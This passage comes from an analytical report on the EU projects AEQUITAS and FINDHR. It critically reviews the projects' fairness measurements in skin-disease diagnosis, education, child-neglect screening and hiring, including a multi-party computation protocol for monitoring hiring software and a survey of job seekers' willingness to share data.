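The equalized odds ratio, as usually defined, divides the lower group true positive rate by the higher one, does the same for false positive rates, and takes the smaller result. The researchers count 0.8 or more as fair, and the number of conditions that met this threshold rose from one to five. For disparate impact they accept 0.8 to 1.25, and the number of conditions outside that range rose from three to four. Overall accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.3%.

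So the synthetic images appear to have evened out error rates with little loss of performance, but there are several reasons to doubt even that. Crops from the same child appear in both the training and the test data, so the network may recognise the child's skin instead of the disease. Bellatreccia and colleagues acknowledge this. They had too few patients to keep each child's crops in only one of the two sets, and they argue that the improvement is informative even if the absolute scores are not. However, the synthetic images imitate the same few darker-skinned children, whose other crops can appear in the test data, so the improvement could come partly from the same overlap.

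The skin-tone labels are a further problem. The table gives results for all nine conditions, although the researchers found darker-skinned patients for only three. In the other six, the "darker" crops probably show mostly lighter-skinned children in poor light, which the researchers say can mislead the software, so the large gain for lice may have little to do with skin colour.

*Addressing Bias and Data Scarcity in AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis* (Bellatreccia, Zama and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives an example of how scarce the data are: the dataset has only one child with black skin and maculopapular rash. The paper also reports tests of a simpler network, which performed best with the largest amount of synthetic data, so evidently no single amount is best in general.

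The 2026 paper states that its results do not justify claims of clinical readiness. AEQUITAS's own *Introduction and background* to the skin case is bolder, stating that disparate impact rose from around 0.5–0.7 to 0.8–1.0 across all conditions. In the two papers, no starting value is below 0.72, and several values moved away from 1. The project may have used other runs, but the published tables do not support its claim.

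The IFM analysis of the same tool was more sceptical. If families used the tool at home, it could miss a disease and delay treatment. If family doctors used it, they could catch such mistakes, but it would no longer prevent many appointments. The analysts advised the team to reconsider whether to build it at all.

### Recruitment, education and child protection

The other cases have far fewer published numbers.

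| Partner and system | Data | Attributes | Measures | Before and after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adecco, candidate ranking | Snapshot of matches between candidates and jobs | Sex, age | Disparate impact, equalized odds and others | Improvement reported without figures |
| Akkodis, recruitment of engineers | 21,377 entries, 2019–2023 | Gender, age, origin, legally protected category | As for Adecco | No figures |
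| University of La Laguna, prediction of school results | 83,857 records from the Canary Islands | Gender, origin, family circumstances | The same, plus conditional demographic disparity | Improvement reported without figures |
| Bologna hospital, detection of child neglect | 35 emergency cases, then over 21,000 admissions | None compared | Recall and accuracy | No mitigation tested |

At Adecco, adversarial debiasing worked best of three mitigations. This method trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output, and trains the first to make that prediction fail. In a separate test of CV screening with a language model, neutralising gendered words narrowed the gaps between groups but did not close them.

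The Akkodis dataset records each stage of a candidate's progress, which could show where in the process people start to fall behind. According to AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* to the case, the company removed citizenship before sharing the data because of the risk of identifying candidates. As a result, researchers cannot use the dataset to test directly for bias by citizenship.

In the education case, the researchers first estimated how much of each pupil's score is explained by circumstances such as parental education. They then trained the model on the remainder, which they interpret as effort. AEQUITAS reports that this gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Whether the correction is fair depends on how the school uses the predictions. For example, a pupil might have a predicted score of 380, which is in the lowest band (below 400). If circumstances lowered that prediction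 by 60 points, the corrected prediction is 440. The correction helps the pupil if the school is looking for talent, but it could cause the pupil to miss out on help if the school is offering extra tuition. Marrero, Marrero and colleagues (2024), in *AI-fairness and equality of opportunity*, likewise found that the bias in predictions depends on whether the aim is to find excellence or underperformance.

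The new measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares groups among pupils who are alike in some respect, such as study time. More models passed as fair once the researchers took study time into account, although the models had not changed. But a child who shares a bedroom or looks after siblings may study less for the reasons that a fairness test should detect.

In the child neglect case, the team gave up on prediction because the data were too limited and too sensitive. It used a language model to extract rules from clinical manuals and turned them into a five-question checklist for emergency doctors. In a manual test on 17 confirmed cases and 18 other children, the checklist caught all 17 cases and wrongly flagged two of the other children. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* to the case gives an accuracy of about 89%, but 33 correct answers out of 35 is 94%. The 89% matches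 the share of other children correctly cleared (16 of 18). The sample is also small, so a checklist that misses one case in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of catching all 17.

Dropping the prediction model was probably the right decision. Still, the aim of the case was to reduce racial and socio-economic bias, and the team reported no comparison between groups. Two of the five questions concern delays in seeking care and signs such as poor hygiene, both of which can reflect poverty.

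### Did AEQUITAS prove its case?

According to the project's overview, AEQUITAS "proved that fairness can be operationalized" as a continuous process throughout a system's life. The six case studies do show that a team can turn legal and social concerns into questions and measures, and apply them to very different kinds of data. They do not show that the process can be continuous, because none of them repeatedly tested a system in use.

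Developers who test their own tool can show that it runs on real data and find where it breaks. Their evidence is most believable when it goes against their interests, as with the advice to reconsider the skin tool. But because they chose the cases and measures themselves and had no comparison group, they can't show that other people would get the same results or that the tool works better than a simpler checklist. The organisations behind the cases were not independent either, since they were project partners.

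Outsiders can check some of this work because the education data are public, as the benchmark dataset *Unfair Inequality in Education* (2024). Only approved users can access the Adecco and Akkodis files. A student project also used the Adecco case, but it came from the University of Bologna, which coordinated AEQUITAS, so it is not independent evidence of demand.

### Uptake and advice to policymakers

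The project's final summary on CORDIS says that EU-level guidance for regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing AI) has adopted AEQUITAS's methods, and that Italy's AI Factory is integrating them. The project's own overview is more tentative, saying that integration with both "would" keep the tools in use.

The evidence from the bodies concerned is indirect. EUSAiR, the EU project that supports national sandboxes, is developing guidance for them, according to AI-on-Demand. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) builds on EUSAiR's plans and describes software that accepts tests from third parties. The Experimenter could in principle supply such tests, but that doesn't confirm its adoption. In Italy, the *Progetto di ricerca e piano delle attività* of the University of Bologna, which led AEQUITAS, describes a research post at the IT4LIA AI Factory to design environments for testing fairness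 and legal compliance. This makes the Italian claim more plausible, though the post's aim is to define a framework, which suggests the work is at an early stage.

AEQUITAS produced handbooks and general lessons for policymakers and regulators. It advises them to judge fairness in its social context, require good data collection before relying on technical corrections, and keep human review, with training for the reviewers. It also warns against substituting synthetic data for data from under-represented groups, and recommends continuous checks over one-off audits. This advice is sensible but broad. The recommendations from individual cases are easier to act on. One is to record which pupils receive extra help, because without that record nobody can tell whether the help works or whether the model's predictions take it into account.

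## A platform trial, a survey and interviews: FINDHR on hiring

FINDHR's researchers designed a protocol for monitoring hiring software continuously, as AEQUITAS recommended, and tested much of it at InfoJobs, a large Spanish job board. They also asked job seekers whether they would supply the data for this monitoring, and what it is like to apply for work through such software.

### How the monitoring protocol works

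An employer who wants to compare shortlisting rates by ethnicity needs special-category data. Consent can lift the GDPR's prohibition on processing such data, but only if applicants give it freely, and they may fear that refusing will count against them. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) therefore have a trusted third party ask for the data. This independent body, such as a research centre or non-profit organisation, then works out the results with the employer through multi-party computation (MPC). These cryptographic methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs.

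The recruitment platform sends each candidate to the third party's web page with a pseudonymous identifier, which later links their answers to their application without using their name. Candidates can disclose characteristics such as ethnicity or decline to answer. The third party turns the answer into a group code, adds a random number called a mask, and sends the sum to the employer. It keeps the negative of the mask as its own share and deletes the original answer.

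Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock's does at 12, and a candidate belongs to group 2. If the mask is 731, the employer receives 2 + 731 = 733. The third party keeps −731, which wraps around to 269. The two shares add up to 1,002, which wraps around to 2. The employer can't infer anything about the candidate's group from 733 alone, because a candidate from group 5 with a mask of 728 would produce the same number, and all masks are equally likely.

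Candidates who decline get a dummy code of −1. With a mask of 412, their shares are 411 and 588, which look like anyone else's, so the employer can't tell who declined.

To calculate a shortlisting rate, the two parties' computers test whether each pair of shares adds up to a given group code, without revealing the code or the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) to either party. They multiply each answer by the employer's record of whether the candidate made the shortlist, add up the products, and divide by the number of donors in the group. They reveal only the group's result. For an intersectional group, such as older women, they multiply the hidden answers for age and gender.

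He and colleagues assume that the employer and the third party do not collude, since anyone with both 733 and 269 can add them up. Candidates also have to trust the third party to delete their answers, because it sees them before splitting them. If the candidate's browser split the answer instead, the third party would never see it.

The results can also reveal personal information about individuals. If an employer shortlists only one person, and the results show that 100% of donors from some ethnic group made the shortlist, the employer learns that person's ethnicity. Frequent updates create a similar risk when only one person applies between two updates. He and colleagues recommend a minimum group size, mainly for statistical reasons, and this would also help with the first problem.

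The paper is inconsistent about when the third party asks for the data. Its legal argument relies on candidates consenting only after they know the hiring result, but in the procedure it describes, they go to the third party's page straight after applying. Asking after the result is better for ensuring that consent is free, but may distort the results if rejected candidates are less willing to help.

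### Small groups and missing donors

For a rate T among n donors, the protocol can report an approximate confidence interval:

T ± z √(T(1 − T) / n)

For the usual 95% interval, z is 1.96. If 25 donors from a group have a shortlisting rate of 20%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25), or about 16 percentage points, so the interval runs from 4% to 36%. If 25 donors from another group have a rate of 40%, the 20-point gap between the two groups has a margin of about 25 points, so the monitor can't rule out chance even though the second group's rate is twice the first's.

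The formula works badly for very small groups. If none of five donors makes the shortlist, it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. He and colleagues suggest alternatives for small samples, such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0% to about 43%.

Neither interval accounts for differences between donors and other applicants. Suppose an employer shortlists 20 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, everyone is equally likely to donate data. In the second, half of the shortlisted applicants donate (10 people) and a quarter of the rejected ones do (20 people). Among donors, the shortlisting rates are then 20% and 33%, although the employer shortlisted 20% of each group.

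One remedy is to weight the donors so that together they resemble the whole applicant pool in traits such as education and experience. Weighting fails if willingness to donate depends on the sensitive attribute itself, which He and colleagues think quite possible. The monitor can then report the full range of results that the missing data allow, but that range may be too wide to act on.

### The InfoJobs trial

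InfoJobs staff built a dashboard around the protocol and ran it on applications from January to June 2024. It processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates to 8,429 job offers in about 46 minutes, so computing time is unlikely to stop a large platform from monitoring its software. In a separate test on synthetic data, MPC gave practically the same results as an ordinary calculation.

But InfoJobs simulated the third party by storing the two sets of shares separately. It used only age and gender, which are not special-category data and which candidates could already choose to give the platform. The trial therefore didn't test whether candidates would consent, or whether an outside body could lawfully collect their ethnicity or religion. The 46 minutes also leave out any delay from two organisations exchanging data over a network.

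Groups are small even in this trial. The average offer drew about 211 applications, which two genders and the trial's three age bands divide into six groups of about 35. At a shortlisting rate of 20%, the margin of error for each group would be about 13 percentage points, even if every applicant donated data. The top age band includes everyone over 37, so good results for applicants around 40 could hide discrimination against people in their fifties.

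He and colleagues found the results harder to interpret than to calculate, as their own example shows. Women make up 39.39% of the applicants for one job, and the researchers call this close to the platform average of 43.30% but significantly higher than the 35.09% for similar jobs. The two gaps are almost the same size, and nobody can tell whether either is meaningful without knowing how many people applied.

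The lack of agreed thresholds also limited the dashboard's use for automatic alerts. A low threshold would flag many harmless differences, while a high one would miss real discrimination, and EU law does not specify a threshold. To measure equal opportunity, a platform would need to know which candidates are qualified. Labelling them by hand is impractical on this scale, so the platform would have to rely on its software's matching scores, which may themselves be biased.

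A data scientist spent about five months on the dashboard, with help from colleagues, and most of the work went into preparing data and refining the display. The paper doesn't report whether women or older candidates did worse on InfoJobs, so it leaves open whether the platform discriminates. It does show that the company could monitor its platform for these two attributes.

### Would job seekers share their data?

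He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries where the GDPR applies. They analysed 795 responses after removing people who failed an attention check or finished in under five minutes. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and sought 300 more non-white participants because the first group was mostly white.

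The survey explained MPC with pictures, and participants had to pass a short comprehension test. Each then chose five times between two versions of the monitoring scheme, and could reject both. The versions differed in seven features, including the payment, the type of data, and the organisation that stores the data. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each option added to a scheme's appeal. They calculated a feature's importance as the gap between its most and least appealing options, divided by the sum of the gaps for all seven features. After making their choices, participants ranked the features directly.

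| Feature | Importance in direct ranking | Importance in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| Type of data | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| Fairness aim | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |

Privacy protection came first in the ranking, but payment had the most influence on choices, followed by who stores the data (20.3%). People may be reluctant to admit that money matters to them. Payment's measured influence also depends on the range offered, which ran from nothing to a $5 gift card. A narrower range would probably have made payment look less important. People who answer surveys for money may also care more about payment than other job seekers do.

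Participants also rated each option from −3 to +3, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0% to 100%. Research centres averaged 77% as holders of the data, non-profit organisations 73%, and commercial companies 57%. The last figure means that participants were only slightly positive about companies on average, not that 57% of them would accept one. Adding distributed storage, the main privacy feature of MPC, to anonymisation and encryption raised acceptance from 76% to 86%.

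Taking part without payment scored only 40%, which is below the neutral point. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on volunteers, because paying them raises the question of whether their consent is freely given. Non-white participants were more willing than white ones to accept basic privacy protection (80% against 74%), so minorities may be less reluctant to donate data than feared. But the survey only asked about a hypothetical monitoring scheme, and agreeing to that is easier than handing over data to a real one.

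### What job seekers reported

To understand people's experiences in more detail, FINDHR worked with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia. WIDE+, an organisation that fights discrimination against women, coordinated the work. Local research teams and host associations, such as PRAKSIS in Greece and Atina in Serbia, held group sessions and ran surveys, according to WIDE+'s *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026). In this kind of participatory research, the people affected help interpret the problem and propose remedies.

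According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Project "FINDHR"* (2022, updated in 2025), many participants felt powerless and frustrated after sending numerous applications and receiving only automated rejections, often outside office hours. Some changed their names, or the spelling, to sound "more Western". Others retouched their photographs to look older or younger, or played down their experience so that software would not reject them as overqualified. Participants also described the transparency, accountability, feedback and human oversight they expected from employers.

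AlgorithmWatch CH takes the timing of the rejections as a sign that probably no human had read the applications. That is possible, but a recruiter can also decide in the afternoon and have the software send the email at night. Applicants rarely see enough of the process to know which happened.

The research can't measure how common discrimination is, because the teams deliberately sought people at higher risk and had no comparison group. Applicants from the majority also get automated rejections, and only a comparison of similar applicants could show who gets more of them. The sessions are better evidence of how people respond to software they can't see. For example, someone who changes their name to get past a filter is harmed even if the filter doesn't exist.

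Job seekers' responses can also make the process worse for everyone. WIDE+'s *Jobseekers and recruiters came together to tackle barriers to non-discriminative AI-assisted hiring* (2026) reports on a workshop with job seekers and recruiters in Berlin in July 2026, where participants described applicants using AI to improve their odds, which produces even more applications. FINDHR itself published a manual on adapting a CV to screening software, which may help the person who reads it but doesn't change the software.

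### Ranking software, synthetic CVs and training

Hiring software usually produces a ranked list, and recruiters give most attention to the top. FINDHR's monitor therefore also measures exposure, each group's share of recruiters' attention. Suppose attention falls with rank as 1/log₂(rank + 1), a common assumption. The first four places then receive weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. If two men come first and two women follow, the women get 36% of the attention although they make up half the list. Swapping the second and third candidates raises this to 41%.

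FINDHR's Python package includes tools to reduce bias in rankings, check their fairness and explain them. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam worked on rankings that are fair to intersectional groups, among other methods. InfoJobs also built a demonstrator that changes the order of candidates and shows how this affects the overall ranking. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (Maddii, 2025), a report on a panel at FINDHR's closing conference, describes the results as "highly encouraging" but gives no figures.

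To test such software without using real applicants' data, the project asked people to donate anonymised CVs and, if they wished, answer questions about sensitive attributes. About 1,100 people donated, and the team at Universitat Pompeu Fabra used their CVs to create about 2,000 synthetic ones. According to CORDIS, most of the donations counted by April 2024 were in Spanish. The team's Anna Gatzioura told the conference that synthetic data are unrepresentative if the originals are. A tool that passes a test on these CVs may therefore still treat Greek or Polish applicants badly. In *Data Donation* (2025), Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo call the donations a "first step" towards more representative data.

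The project also published three guides. The Software Development Guide is for people who design and build hiring tools. The Impact Assessment and Auditing Framework explains how to look for bias in the data, the model and the output. The Equality Monitoring Protocol sets out the legal and technical requirements for checking a system in use. A free 30-hour course covers ethics, law and fair ranking for developers, human-resources staff and others. CORDIS contains no evidence on whether people who took the course changed how they build or use software.

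### The three toolkits

FINDHR condensed its advice into toolkits for software developers, human-resources staff and policymakers, since each group controls different decisions. FINDHR's *Just Hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-powered software for recruitment* advises developers to show recruiters less personal information, and to show it later in the process. It also advises them to explain the software's suggestions and test the whole system in realistic settings, because components that pass tests individually can still produce a biased result together. The toolkit for human-resources staff recommends action at several levels of an organisation.

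The policymaker toolkit contains ten recommendations, and WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) sets out the main ones. The first is an explicit definition of intersectional discrimination in EU law. WIDE+ argues that audits can't detect such discrimination accurately without one. That claim is too strong, since a tester can compare white women with white men without a legal definition. A definition would help more in court, where claims based on a combination of attributes have been hard to win.

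FINDHR also calls for mandatory testing, independent audits and monitoring throughout a tool's life, because a tool that passes every test before launch can behave differently with other applicants in another labour market. The AI Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, but He and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how.

The third proposal would make employers disclose when and how they use algorithmic tools. Job seekers would gain enforceable rights to a meaningful explanation and human review, and could bring claims collectively. The case for collective claims is strong, because one rejected applicant can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions and has little to gain from a lawsuit. Nele Roekens of Unia, Belgium's equality body, made a similar point at the closing conference. Roekens said that few people complain formally, partly because they lack information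 and partly because the effort seems out of proportion to the likely result (Keita, 2025, *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination*).

FINDHR's fourth demand is that the EU resolve the conflict between data protection and bias testing, and it offers MPC as part of the solution. This advice is partly out of date, because the Digital Omnibus has since given employers an explicit exception for bias detection. The exception bans sharing data with other parties, but the ban may not apply to the MPC protocol, which relies on candidates' consent rather than on the exception. The protocol could still appeal to employers who would prefer never to hold a list of their applicants' religions.

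FINDHR wants policymakers to require that equality bodies, civil society and affected groups be involved in designing and evaluating hiring systems. It argues that developers can't solve a social problem alone.

### Objections and official reactions

Asia Biega of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, who worked on the protocol, told the conference that multi-party computation (MPC) is clear in theory but so hard to implement that organisations may prefer other solutions. Biega and colleagues describe their protocol as legally compliant, but they also want EU guidelines on who may serve as the third party, how to govern it, and how often to monitor. Until regulators answer these questions, an employer who adopts the protocol takes on some legal risk.

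Anna Via, head of AI at InfoJobs, was more worried about companies doing nothing while they wait for a perfect system. Via said that recruiters want a practical set of rules, but that AI tools are too complex and too poorly understood for one set to fit every case, and suggested that companies start with an audit. The advice is reasonable, though it comes from a company that sells recruitment services and had already invested in the tools. Maddii said that InfoJobs's sales teams and larger clients liked the idea of measuring fairness, but the report doesn't say whether any client paid for it or changed a hiring decision because of it.

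WIDE+ sent a summary of the policymaker toolkit to more than 270 members of the European Parliament and relevant offices. The closest thing to an official reaction came from the conference panel, which included speakers from Unia, Equinet (the European network of equality bodies) and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The panel supported continuous monitoring, collective redress and clearer rules on sensitive data. But FINDHR had organised the event, and the panellists' views do not commit their institutions. David Reichel of the Agency for Fundamental Rights said that enforcement requires robust data on discrimination in recruitment. The agency was preparing its own report with practical guidance on using AI in hiring.
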